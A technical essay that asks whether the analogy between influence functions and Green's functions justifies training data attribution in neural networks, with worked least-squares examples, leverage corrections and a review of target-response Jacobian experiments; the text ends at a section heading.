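# Influence functions as Green's functions: does the analogy justify training data attribution in neural networks?

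## Impulse responses, Green's functions and the influence of a training example

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns a real-valued score for each training example. If a neural network labels a photograph "dog", for example, the method scores every photograph in the training set by its estimated contribution to that label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses such scores to debug models, find errors in datasets and construct attacks that alter the training data.

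The direct way to score an example is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Scoring all $n$ examples this way takes $n$ further training runs, far too many for a large dataset. Influence functions are a shortcut from statistics that replaces the deletion with a derivative, the rate at which the trained model changes with the example's weight in training.

Physicists and engineers have long used a similar method. They disturb a system at a single point and record the response, which they call an impulse response or, more generally, a Green's function. If the system is linear, the responses to disturbances at each point determine its response to any disturbance. An influence function is also a response to a disturbance at a single point, in this case one training example. Whether this resemblance is a reason to trust influence functions in neural networks depends on which properties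 of linear systems carry over, so it helps to begin with a system that has all of them.

### What point inputs reveal about a linear system

A system, in this sense, is anything that turns an input into an output. It is linear if it obeys superposition, which has two parts. Multiplying the input by some factor multiplies the output by the same factor (scaling), and the output for two inputs together is the sum of the outputs for each alone (additivity). Writing $R(f)$ for the response to an input $f$, both parts fit in one line:

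$$R(af + bg) = a\,R(f) + b\,R(g).$$

Take a taut string, fixed at both ends, with three beads on it at equal distances. Hang weights $f_1, f_2, f_3$ on the beads and they sag by $u_1, u_2, u_3$. With convenient units, the balance of forces on the beads is

$$2u_1 - u_2 = f_1, \qquad -u_1 + 2u_2 - u_3 = f_2, \qquad -u_2 + 2u_3 = f_3.$$

A unit weight on the first bead alone gives sags of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On the middle bead it gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and on the last bead 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. We can use these responses to find the sags for a weight of 4 on the first bead and 8 on the last, without hanging the weights or solving the equations again. Four times the first response is (3, 2, 1), eight times the last is (2, 4, 6), and the sum is (5, 6, 7). Putting these sags back into the equations gives the correct loads of 4, 0 and 8.

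Three measurements are enough to predict the response to any load, because every load is a sum of scaled unit weights and, by superposition, the response is the same sum of scaled unit responses. In matrix form, the three equations are $Ku = f$, where $K$ is the stiffness matrix of the string, and the solution is $u = K^{-1}f$. The columns of $K^{-1}$ are the three unit responses.

That inverse is the Green's function of the beaded string. For a continuous string, with no beads and a load $f(s)$ spread along it, the Green's function $G(x,s)$ is the sag at $x$ under a unit load concentrated at the single point $s$, and the sum over beads becomes an integral:

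$$u(x) = \int G(x,s)\,f(s)\,ds.$$

The concentrated unit load is an idealisation in which a total mass of one sits at a single point. Mathematicians write it as a Dirac delta, $\delta$.

An impulse response is the same thing in time. If a tank leaks half its water every hour, pouring in one litre gives hourly readings of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Pouring in four litres at the start and two more at the second hour gives 4, 2, 3 and 1.5, which is four copies of the impulse response plus two copies that start two hours late. Because the tank behaves the same at every hour, one recording, shifted as needed, is enough. Each bead needs its own recording, and so does each document in a training set, because no shift turns the response to one document into the response to another.

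Nobody can apply a true impulse, so an engineer tests a loudspeaker with a short pulse of finite size. If the pulse is too strong, the loudspeaker stops responding linearly, and the recording is of little use for predicting its response to other signals. The string's equations likewise hold only while the sags are small.

### Training as a response to weights

A model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, $\theta$. A loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction.

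The string is a fair analogy for a model at a minimum of the training loss. Each training example pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and at the minimum these pulls cancel, so the average gradient is zero. The Hessian corresponds to the string's stiffness. An extra pull moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

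When training is treated as a system, the natural input is a list of weights, one per training example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) multiplies each example's loss by a weight $\beta_i$ before adding it to the total. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting a single weight to 0 removes that example. The output is any number computed from the trained parameters, such as the loss on one test example.

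The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the value of such an output after retraining the model without that example, minus its value before. If the loss on a test photograph rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the effect is +0.04, and the example was helping with that photograph. An influence score is a prediction of this effect made without retraining.

Single removals often change a large model very little, so researchers also test scores on larger cuts. A common yardstick is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. Draw a random subset $S$ of the training set, often half of it, and retrain on $S$ alone. Predict the resulting output by adding up the scores $s_i$ of all the examples left out:

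$$\text{predicted output} = \text{output with all data} + \sum_{i \notin S} s_i.$$

We repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

Suppose four subsets have predicted losses of 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.40, and the retrained models have actual losses of 0.20, 0.90, 0.50 and 1.70. The predicted ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the actual ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, so the rank correlation is 0.8, which is high even though none of the predictions was close to the actual loss. The LDS does test whether effects add up, since each prediction is a sum over thousands of removals, but it only checks whether the sums rank the subsets correctly. A method whose scores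 were all ten times too small would get the same LDS as one with the right scale.

### Hampel's influence curve

The statistical idea behind influence scores is older than neural networks of any practical size. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as a mean or a median, and one can regard it as a function $T$ of a whole distribution $F$. The statistician Frank Hampel studied what happens to $T(F)$ when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution moves to a single point $z$. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, give his definition in its textbook form:

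$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\delta_z$ is a point mass at $z$, the same delta that represents a concentrated load on a string. The influence curve is thus the derivative of the estimator in the direction of this point mass.

The data 2, 4 and 9 have mean 5. Mixing in a share $\varepsilon$ at $z$ changes the mean to $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 5 + \varepsilon z$, so the influence, which is the derivative in $\varepsilon$, is $z - 5$. It is 4 at $z = 9$ and 1000 at $z = 1005$. Because the influence is unbounded, a single extreme observation can move the mean by any amount. For the median of a smooth distribution, the influence is bounded. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the derivative as a way to study how robust an estimator is to small local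 disturbances. Explaining the output of one fitted model in terms of its data was a later application.

The influence curve also gives a formula for larger changes. If the distribution moves from $F$ to some nearby $G$, then

$$T(G) = T(F) + \int \mathrm{IF}(z;T,F)\,d(G-F)(z) + \text{remainder}.$$

Statisticians call this the von Mises expansion. Apart from the last term, the remainder, it has the same form as the string's integral, which multiplies the response for each point by the amount of input at that point and sums over all points. The remainder is zero for both the string and the mean. For example, dropping the 9 leaves a distribution with half its mass at 2 and half at 4. The influences at those points are −3 and −1, and their average, −2, is exactly the change in the mean from 5 to 3. For most other estimators the remainder is not zero, but Singh and colleagues keep only the first-order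 part because it usually dominates and because higher-order terms are hard to compute for a neural network.

Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum written at Bell Laboratories, connects the derivative to removal. The ordinary jackknife is a procedure that omits one observation at a time and recomputes the estimate, mainly to learn how variable the estimate is. Jackknifing all $n$ observations means computing all $n$ leave-one-out effects. Jaeckel's variant gives the observation slightly less weight than the others, instead of none, and lets the shortfall go to zero. If the weight of observation $i$ falls by $\varepsilon$ from its usual $1/n$, the estimate changes by

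$$-\varepsilon D_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 D_{ii} - \dots,$$

where $D_i$ and $D_{ii}$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that weight. At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the observation is gone and the series describes its full removal. Most of what later authors would do with influence scores amounts to keeping the first term of this series and setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/n$.

Jaeckel also proves that the first derivatives, weighted by each observation's share of the data, always sum to zero. For 2, 4 and 9 they are −3, −1 and 4. They sum to zero because multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the estimate, so an observation can gain influence only relative to the rest.

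### The influence formula for a trained model

Koh and Liang take the same derivative for a model trained by minimising a loss. They assume that the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. They then add a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one example $z$ and track how the minimum moves.

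The derivation is short. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ the pulls must cancel again:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The sum contributes the Hessian times the movement of the parameters, and the extra term contributes the example's own gradient:

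$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

In words: the example pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the curvature of the whole training loss determines how far they give way. Removing the example means $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which flips the sign. One more application of the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a predicted change in the loss on a test example:

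$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z$. The right-hand side is the influence score. A positive score is a prediction that the test loss would rise without the example.

The equation in the middle of this derivation, $H \cdot (\text{movement}) = -\nabla L(z)$, has the same form as $Ku = f$. The Hessian $H$ corresponds to the stiffness matrix $K$, and the training example's negative gradient corresponds to the load $f$. A column of $H^{-1}$ is the response to a unit load on one parameter, but a training example, although a single point in data space, loads many parameters at once, in proportion to its negative gradient.

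The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example is scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed the scores for a test image of a 7 with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training image of a 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. When they included it, many of the 7s were scored as harmful, because to the model they looked very different from the test image. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the resistance that the other training points offer. An example has more influence if it pulls in a direction in which the rest of the data varies little.

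The string's Green's function is also symmetric. A unit weight on the last bead lowers the first by 0.25, and a unit weight on the first lowers the last by the same amount. We can therefore find how a weight on any bead would move the first by hanging one unit weight on the first bead and measuring all three sags. The Hessian is symmetric too, and Koh and Liang use this in their algorithm. They compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ once for a given test example, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

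The mean again provides a simple check. It minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, a loss whose second derivative is 1. For the data 2, 4 and 9, the gradient at 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the derivative of the parameter is 4, which agrees with Hampel's curve. The score for removing 9 is then −4/3, while the leave-one-out effect is −2. In least squares, this gap has an exact expression. Hampel's version gave −2 without error because his mixture always has a total weight of one. In that mixture, as Singh and colleagues work out, removal corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/(n-1)$, here −1/2, rather than $-1/n$. The two values are nearly equal for a large training set. Whether the response is linear therefore depends on whether the input is the mixture weight or extra weight on one example's loss.

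The approximation can be very good for models that satisfy the assumptions and have plenty of data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal. The changes in test loss closely matched the predictions. They also ran the comparison on a convolutional neural network, where the assumptions fail.

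### One name, two histories

"Influence function" has two meanings in mathematics, and the shared name makes the two concepts look more closely related than the historical record supports. In differential equations and mechanics, it is another name for a Green's function, because $G(x,s)$ gives the influence of a load at $s$ on the sag at $x$. The British mathematician George Green developed this concept in the 1820s. In statistics, the influence function is Hampel's derivative. It is safer to call the first a "Green's function" and the second an "influence function".

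The statistical line has a documented pedigree. Jaeckel follows the treatment of differentiable statistical functions that Richard von Mises published in 1947, and reports that Hampel defined the same derivative in 1968 and chose the name "influence curve" because it expresses "the influence on T of adding a small mass" to the distribution at a point. The memorandum even contains the later machine-learning formula in miniature. For an estimate that solves $\sum_i w_i\,h(X_i,T) = 0$, Jaeckel finds the derivative with respect to the weight of observation $k$ to be

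$$-\frac{h(X_k,T)}{\sum_i w_i\,h_2(X_i,T)},$$

where $h_2$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to the parameter. Let $h$ be the gradient of a loss and the denominator is a Hessian with a single entry. Koh and Liang, 45 years later, present the technique as a classic of robust statistics and credit work by Cook and Weisberg from the early 1980s.

Influence functions do not appear to have a documented origin in Green's functions, and the ordinary meaning of "influence" is enough to explain the shared name. The two concepts do share a mathematical form, in which the input is a point mass, a linear equation gives the response, and a sum or integral combines point responses into larger ones. An argument from one to the other therefore has to rest on this form alone, and it holds only to the extent that a trained network has that form.

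### The argument in five premises

This similarity suggests an argument. The Green's function of a linear system determines the system's response to every input. An influence function is a trained model's response to a point input. Therefore, influence functions correctly attribute a neural network's behaviour to its training data. This version skips several steps, and the full argument needs five premises.

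1. The derivative exists. A small change in the weight of one example has to move the trained model smoothly to one definite new place. Koh and Liang get this from strict convexity. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) states the requirement more directly: an optimal solution must exist and be unique as the example's weight varies.

2. The computed scores equal that derivative. For a model with $p$ parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is hopeless when $p$ runs to millions. Every practical method approximates, and the premise is that the approximations arrive at the derivative and not at some other quantity.

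3. Effects scale and add up to the size of change that matters. A derivative concerns an infinitesimal change of weight. Removing an example is a finite change, and many questions concern far more than one example, such as all the documents by one author or half of the training set. Superposition has to hold, at least approximately, over that whole distance.

4. The counterfactual predicted is the one asked about. The formula tracks how a minimum moves when a weight changes. A person who wonders what a network would have done without a certain document usually has a different event in mind, a new training run with its own random starting point, order of examples and stopping time. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that influence functions take no account of the optimiser or of when in training an example appeared.

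5. A correct counterfactual amounts to an attribution. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* defines the aim as measuring how much each example contributes to a prediction, and then offers the change in parameters after removal as the straightforward, if impractical, way to assess it. How much something contributed and what would change without it are different questions on their face, and the premise is that an answer to the second is also an answer to the first.

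## Changing a training label and removing an example

Someone who finds a wrong label in a training set can correct the label or delete the example. In least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, predictions are exactly linear in the labels, so a Green's function gives the effect of any label correction, however large. The effect of deleting an example is not linear, so the third premise of the argument (that effects scale and add up) can fail for deletions even in this simple linear model.

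Three data points are enough to show this. Let the inputs be $x = 1, 2, 3$ and let the targets, the values that the model should predict, be $y = 1, 2, 6$. A class label is one kind of target. Fit a line through the origin, $\hat y = \theta x$, by minimising the sum of squared errors:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643.$$

The fitted values are 1.643, 3.286 and 4.929. The residuals, target minus fitted value, are −0.643, −1.286 and 1.071.

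### The hat matrix

The targets appear only in the numerator of this formula, and each has a fixed multiplier. If the third target was mistyped and should be 20, correcting it adds 14 to the target and $14 \times 3/14 = 3$ to $\theta$. Refitting the line gives the same answer, $\theta = 65/14 \approx 4.643$. A correction a thousand times larger would have a thousand times the effect, and the effects of correcting several targets add up.

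In terms of predictions, a unit change in target $j$ moves the prediction at $x_i$ by $x_i x_j/14$. These responses form a matrix:

$$\hat y = P y, \qquad P = \frac{1}{14}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3\\ 2 & 4 & 6\\ 3 & 6 & 9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Statisticians call $P$ the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into $\hat{y}$. Each column is the response of all the predictions to a unit change in one target, just as each column of $K^{-1}$ was the response of all the beads to a unit weight on one of them. The hat matrix is therefore an exact Green's function for changes of any size to the targets. With several inputs per example, $x_i$ becomes a vector, the 14 becomes the matrix $A = \sum x_i x_i^\top$, and the entries of $P$ become $x_i^\top A^{-1} x_j$.

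Some other methods also have this property, and training need not run to completion. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, proves a version for gradient descent on fixed features, where the model is a weighted sum of functions of the input that do not change in training. Each step multiplies the current weights by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed linear function of the targets, so after any number of steps the weights are a constant plus a linear function of the targets. In the three-point example, gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ with a step size that halves the remaining distance each time reaches 0.821 after one step and 1.232 after two. A unit change in the third target changes $\theta$ by half of $3/14$ after one step and by three quarters of $3/14$ after two.

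The proof covers momentum, weight decay and small batches in a preset order, but not networks whose features depend on the labels, as they usually do. This obstacle disappears in the limit of infinite width. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network, fully trained on squared error, makes the same predictions as kernel regression, whose predictions are linear in the targets. This guarantee does not extend to networks of ordinary width.

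### Deleting an example changes the stiffness

Deleting the third point subtracts 18 from the numerator and 9 from the denominator. The new fit is $\theta = 5/5 = 1$, a change of −0.643.

The influence score comes from the formula for a trained model. With a loss of $\tfrac12(y - \theta x)^2$, the gradient at the third point is $-1.071 \times 3 = -3.214$ and the Hessian of the average loss is $14/3$. The predicted change in $\theta$ is

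$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{14}\cdot(-3.214) = -0.230,$$

which has the right sign but is too small by a factor of 2.8.

If the third point has weight $w$, the fit is $\theta(w) = (5 + 18w)/(5 + 9w)$. The influence function correctly gives the slope of this curve at $w = 1$, which is 0.230, but the curve gets steeper as $w$ falls.

| Change in the third point's weight | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
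|---|---|---|
| 1% removed | −0.00230 | −0.00231 |
| 10% removed | −0.0230 | −0.0245 |
| 50% removed | −0.115 | −0.169 |
| All removed | −0.230 | −0.643 |
| Weight doubled | +0.230 | +0.140 |

Removing only a tenth of the point's weight still leaves the prediction off by about 7%. The error reverses in the last row, where the influence function overstates the effect of adding a second copy of the point because the first copy already pulls the line toward it.

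The beaded string behaves the same way if we change the string and keep its loads fixed. Loads of 4, 0 and 8 gave sags of 5, 6 and 7. Adding a supporting spring of stiffness 1 under the middle bead reduces the sags to 3.5, 3 and 5.5, and a spring of stiffness 2 reduces them to 3, 2 and 5. Doubling the spring's stiffness therefore increases the middle bead's rise only from 3 to 4. The sags are still linear in the loads, but superposition doesn't apply to changes in the string itself. Correcting a label changes only the load $f$ in $Ku = f$, whereas deleting an example also changes $K$.

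Hampel's mixture avoided this problem for the mean of 2, 4 and 9 by keeping the total weight at one, which works because every observation contributes equally to the denominator. In the three-point regression, the points contribute 1, 4 and 9, so shifting weight between them changes the denominator even when the total weight stays the same.

### The leverage correction

The error has an exact formula. The full fit satisfies $A\theta = \sum x_i y_i$. After we delete an example with input $x$ and target $y$, the new parameters $\theta_-$ satisfy

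$$(A - xx^\top)\,\theta_- = A\theta - xy.$$

Subtract $(A - xx^\top)\theta$ from both sides, and write $r = y - x^\top\theta$ for the example's residual in the full fit:

$$(A - xx^\top)(\theta_- - \theta) = -x\,r.$$

The influence function's equation has the same right-hand side but keeps the old matrix $A$ on the left. This is like applying the correct load to a string that still includes the deleted example's stiffness.

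To get the exact answer we need the inverse of $A - xx^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, gives it in terms of the inverse we already have:

$$(A - xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1 - h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1} x.$$

Multiplying by $-xr$ and collecting terms leaves

$$\theta_- - \theta = -\frac{A^{-1}x\,r}{1 - h}.$$

The numerator is the influence score. The example's leverage, $h$, is its diagonal entry in the hat matrix, which measures how far the prediction at that example moves when its own target moves by one. For the third point, $h = 9/14$, so $1/(1 - h) = 2.8$, which is the missing factor. The formula also explains the earlier discrepancy for the mean, where the score for removing 9 was −4/3 but the true effect was −2. A mean is a least-squares fit in which every $x$ is 1, so each of the three observations has leverage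 1/3 and the factor is 1.5.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes leverage as a measure of whether an example's inputs are outliers among the other inputs. Leverage does not depend on the targets. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and when the fit is unique they add up to the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a thousand examples, the average leverage is therefore 0.01, and the typical correction is about 1%. With almost as many parameters as examples, the average is close to 1 and the correction is large.

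Statisticians have known the formula since the 1970s, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, found that machine-learning researchers widely regarded influence functions as accurate for linear models. They proved that the error can change which example ranks first. In one of their illustrations, influence scores rank point 8 first, but deleting point 1, which has the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, used a generalised form of the same factor for logistic regression, where it is no longer exact.

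If the output of interest is a loss, the curvature of that loss adds a further error to the estimate. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives this error for the squared error on the deleted example itself. The influence estimate of the rise in squared error is $2r^2h$. Correcting for leverage gives $2r^2h/(1-h)$, and the exact rise exceeds this corrected estimate by $r^2h^2/(1-h)^2$. For the third point, the influence estimate is 1.48, the corrected estimate is 4.13, and the exact rise is 7.85. The squared error goes from 1.15 to 9 because the line fitted without that point predicts 3 where the target is 6.

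### The same series in physics

The leverage factor is the sum of a geometric series:

$$\frac{1}{1-h} = 1 + h + h^2 + h^3 + \dots$$

Keeping only the leading 1 in the series gives the influence function. For the third point, the first one, two and three terms give changes in $\theta$ of −0.230, −0.377 and −0.472. It takes eleven terms to come within 1% of the exact value, −0.643.

Each term corresponds to a change in the label. Removing an example whose target lies exactly on the fitted line doesn't change the fit, so we can try to cancel the third point by moving its target from 6 to the fitted value, 4.929. Refitting changes $\theta$ by −0.230, which is exactly the influence score. But it also lowers the line to 4.240 at $x = 3$, so the target is above the line again. Moving the target to 4.240 and refitting brings the total change in $\theta$ to −0.377. Each gap between the target and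 the line is $h$ times the previous one, and the process converges to a target of 3 and a $\theta$ of 1, the same fit as deleting the point. In least squares, deleting an example is equivalent to changing its target by $-r/(1-h)$, here −3. The hat matrix gives the exact effect of that change, but the size of the change depends on the example's leverage as well as its residual.

Physicists meet the same series when they put a defect into a crystal. Rhodes, Kohsaka and colleagues (2026), in *Quasiparticle interference as a tool to study quantum materials*, review the method. Let $G_0$ be the Green's function for electrons in the perfect crystal and $V$ the disturbance due to the defect. The Green's function $G$ of the imperfect crystal satisfies the Dyson equation,

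$$G = G_0 + G_0 V G.$$

The unknown $G$ appears on both sides. Substituting the right-hand side into itself over and over produces

$$G = G_0 + G_0VG_0 + G_0VG_0VG_0 + \dots,$$

in which each further term accounts for electrons that scatter off the defect one more time. If the defect is weak, one can keep only the term with a single scattering, which physicists call the Born approximation.

In the regression, $G_0 = A^{-1}$, $V = xx^\top$, and $G$ is the inverse after deletion. Each additional scattering contributes one factor of $h = x^\top A^{-1}x$. In the three-point example, $G_0$ is $1/14$ and the series sums to $1/5$, the inverse of the denominator after deletion. The influence function corresponds to the Born approximation. *Effect of impurities in high-symmetry lattice positions* (2009), a paper on graphene, contains an even closer match. Its impurity is separable, which means that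 its matrix factors into a product as $xx^\top$ does, and the series for its Green's function is again geometric.

The leverage series in regression converges for every example with leverage below 1, whereas the physicists' series may fail to converge if the defect is strong. If an example's leverage is exactly 1, some combination of the parameters depends on that example alone, so no unique fit exists without it.

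This parallel is more exact than the general resemblance between influence functions and impulse responses, but it gives less support to the argument based on that resemblance. A Green's function determines the response to any source in a fixed medium. When the medium changes, physicists need the whole series, and they stop at the first term only when they have reason to think the change is weak.

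### Deletions that do not add up

Deletions also interact. In the three-point example, deleting the second point alone raises $\theta$ by 0.257, and deleting the third alone lowers it by 0.643. These changes sum to −0.386, but deleting both points leaves only the first, so $\theta$ becomes 1, a change of −0.643. Deleting the second point makes no difference once the third is gone, because the first two points each give a slope of 1.

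Hu and colleagues give the general formula for a set $S$ of deleted examples. The number $h$ becomes a matrix $M_S$, the block of the hat matrix that belongs to those examples, and the geometric series becomes

$$(I - M_S)^{-1} = I + M_S + M_S^2 + \dots$$

Using the identity matrix alone gives the sum of the influence scores. The off-diagonal entries of $M_S$ describe how strongly each deleted example's target affects the predictions for the other deleted examples. Correcting each score only for its own example's leverage omits these effects.

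Suppose two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.4. By Hu and colleagues' formula for identical copies, deleting both has six times the effect of deleting one, because when only one is deleted, the remaining copy still keeps the fitted line close to where it was. As the leverage of each copy approaches one half, the ratio grows without limit. Their analysis also covers the opposite case, where deleting a second example partly undoes the effect of deleting the first.

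### Labels and weights in a neural network

A neural network has no hat matrix, but one can differentiate its predictions with respect to its training targets. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, call the result the target-response Jacobian:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction at a test point $i$ and $y_j$ is the target of training example $j$. For least squares, $J$ is the hat matrix extended to test points, and it does not depend on the targets. For a network, $J$ can change with the targets, so it is a Green's function only for small changes around the trained model.

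Their main theorem connects $J$ to the influence function. For squared error, $\tfrac12(f - y)^2$, the proof takes a few lines. Let $\psi_j$ be the gradient of the network's output at training input $j$ with respect to the parameters. The gradient of that example's loss is $-r_j\psi_j$, where $r_j = y_j - f_j$ is the residual. Now make two small changes of size $\delta$, one at a time:

- Raising the target $y_j$ by $\delta$ changes the gradient of that example's loss by $-\delta\,\psi_j$.
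- Raising the example's weight from 1 to $1 + \delta$ changes its contribution to the training gradient by $-\delta\,r_j\psi_j$.

In both cases the parameters move until the total gradient is zero again, and the same inverse Hessian determines how far. The same test-point gradients then convert that movement into changed predictions. The two responses differ only by the factor $r_j$, so

$$\mathcal{I}_{ij} = J_{ij}\,r_j,$$

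where $\mathcal{I}_{ij}$ is the derivative of prediction $i$ with respect to the weight of example $j$.

The identity is exact wherever the training gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. It doesn't require a convex loss or the best possible trained network. It also holds with an approximate Hessian, as long as both sides use the same one. For logistic and Poisson regression losses, the factor is again the residual. For classifiers with several classes, each example has one residual per class, and the influence is a sum over classes. The identity fails for absolute error, because nudging a target has no effect as long as it stays on the same side of the fitted value, while changing the example's weight generally does.

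To first order, removing an example has the same effect as moving its target by $-r_j$, onto the model's current prediction. For the third point, this effect is $-3/14 \times 1.071 = -0.230$. This move was also the first step in the series of target moves above.

The identity shows why influence is a poor guide to the effect of changing labels. Geertsema and Geertsema cite work by Richardson and colleagues, who used it to choose which labels to flip, ranking training points by their influence on a measure of fairness and flipping the labels of the highest-ranked ones. In the three-point example, raising every target by 1 raises $\theta$ by $6/14$. Influence multiplies each response by its residual before summing, which gives a total of zero. In a classifier, influence assigns one number to each pair of training example and prediction, so the number is the same whether a mislabelled 3 should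 have been a 5 or an 8.

Influence scores have a further problem when a model fits its training data very closely, because they shrink along with the residuals. Geertsema and Geertsema work through kernel ridge regression, in which a penalty $\lambda$ stops the model from fitting every target exactly. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the residuals $r$ and the influence scores vanish while $J$ stays finite. Deleting an example can still change the predictions considerably, because its leverage $h$ approaches 1 at the same time and $r/(1-h)$ can settle at a value well away from zero.

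### How linear were the networks?

Geertsema and Geertsema tested $J$ by changing targets and refitting networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function (tanh). They trained the networks until the gradient was almost exactly zero. The tabular datasets were Friedman #1, a synthetic regression problem with 2,000 training examples; MAGIC Gamma, 14,265 simulated observations by a gamma-ray telescope; and HIGGS, a million simulated particle collisions. They also trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with about 41,000 parameters compared with 769 to 3,841 for the tabular networks.

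In these four tests, each refit changed the target of a single training example. The change was between 0.1 and 1 standard deviation of the targets on Friedman #1. On the other three datasets, each refit moved between 0.01 and 0.30 of the label from one class to another. A fifth test changed many targets at once. California Housing lists median house values for 20,640 districts but records every value above \$500,000 as \$500,001, which affects 965 districts. Geertsema and Geertsema raised these capped values in the training data by 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and compared the shifts in 5,160 held-out predictions with those from a refit.

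They measured agreement by $R^2$ without rescaling, because rank correlations ignore the size of an effect. A value of 1 means every predicted shift equals the refitted one. Predicting the average shift every time would score 0, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than that.

| Dataset | Change to the targets | $R^2$ of $J$ | $R^2$ of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | one target, 0.1 to 1 standard deviation | 0.998 | −0.416 |
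| MAGIC Gamma | one label, 0.01 to 0.30 | 1.000 | −0.203 |
| HIGGS | one label, 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.991 | −0.208 |
| MNIST | one label, 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.924 | −0.203 |
| California Housing | all capped values, +5% | 1.000 | 0.213 |
| California Housing | all capped values, +10% | 0.996 | 0.215 |
| California Housing | all capped values, +20% | 0.994 | 0.237 |
| California Housing | all capped values, +50% | 0.977 | 0.274 |

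The poor results for influence are not evidence against using it for deletions. Every refit changed targets rather than removing an example, so the refits tested influence on a task it was not designed for, as Geertsema and Geertsema themselves point out.

The results for $J$ bear directly on superposition, but some are weaker evidence than they appear, because changing one label in a million by at most 0.30 barely disturbs a network, and any smooth response looks linear over such a small change. The housing test is more demanding. It changes about one training target in twenty, by up to \$250,000 each, and the linear prediction still accounts for nearly all of the variation in the shifts. The error grows with the size of the change, however. An $R^2$ of 0.977 means that the typical error is about 15% of the spread of the actual shifts, compared with about 6% for the 10% increase. This test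 used a single random seed.

MNIST is the least linear case, with a typical error of more than a quarter of the spread, even though each refit changed only one image's label. The larger network's response was probably more curved. Numerical error in inverting the Hessian is unlikely to explain the result, since the solutions were accurate to about one part in a million. When Geertsema and Geertsema replaced the exact Hessian with a common approximation, the score on MNIST fell further, to 0.74.

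Each refit started from the parameters of the network already trained on the original targets. Geertsema and Geertsema chose this because $J$ describes how that particular solution moves, whereas training from a random start can end at a different minimum. The high scores therefore show that, in small networks with smooth activations and a penalty on large parameters, a nearby solution shifts almost linearly with the targets. They do not cover a network retrained from scratch or the complete correction of a class label, which is a change of 1, more than three times the largest label change in these tests.

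## What a derivative leaves out when the response is non-linear

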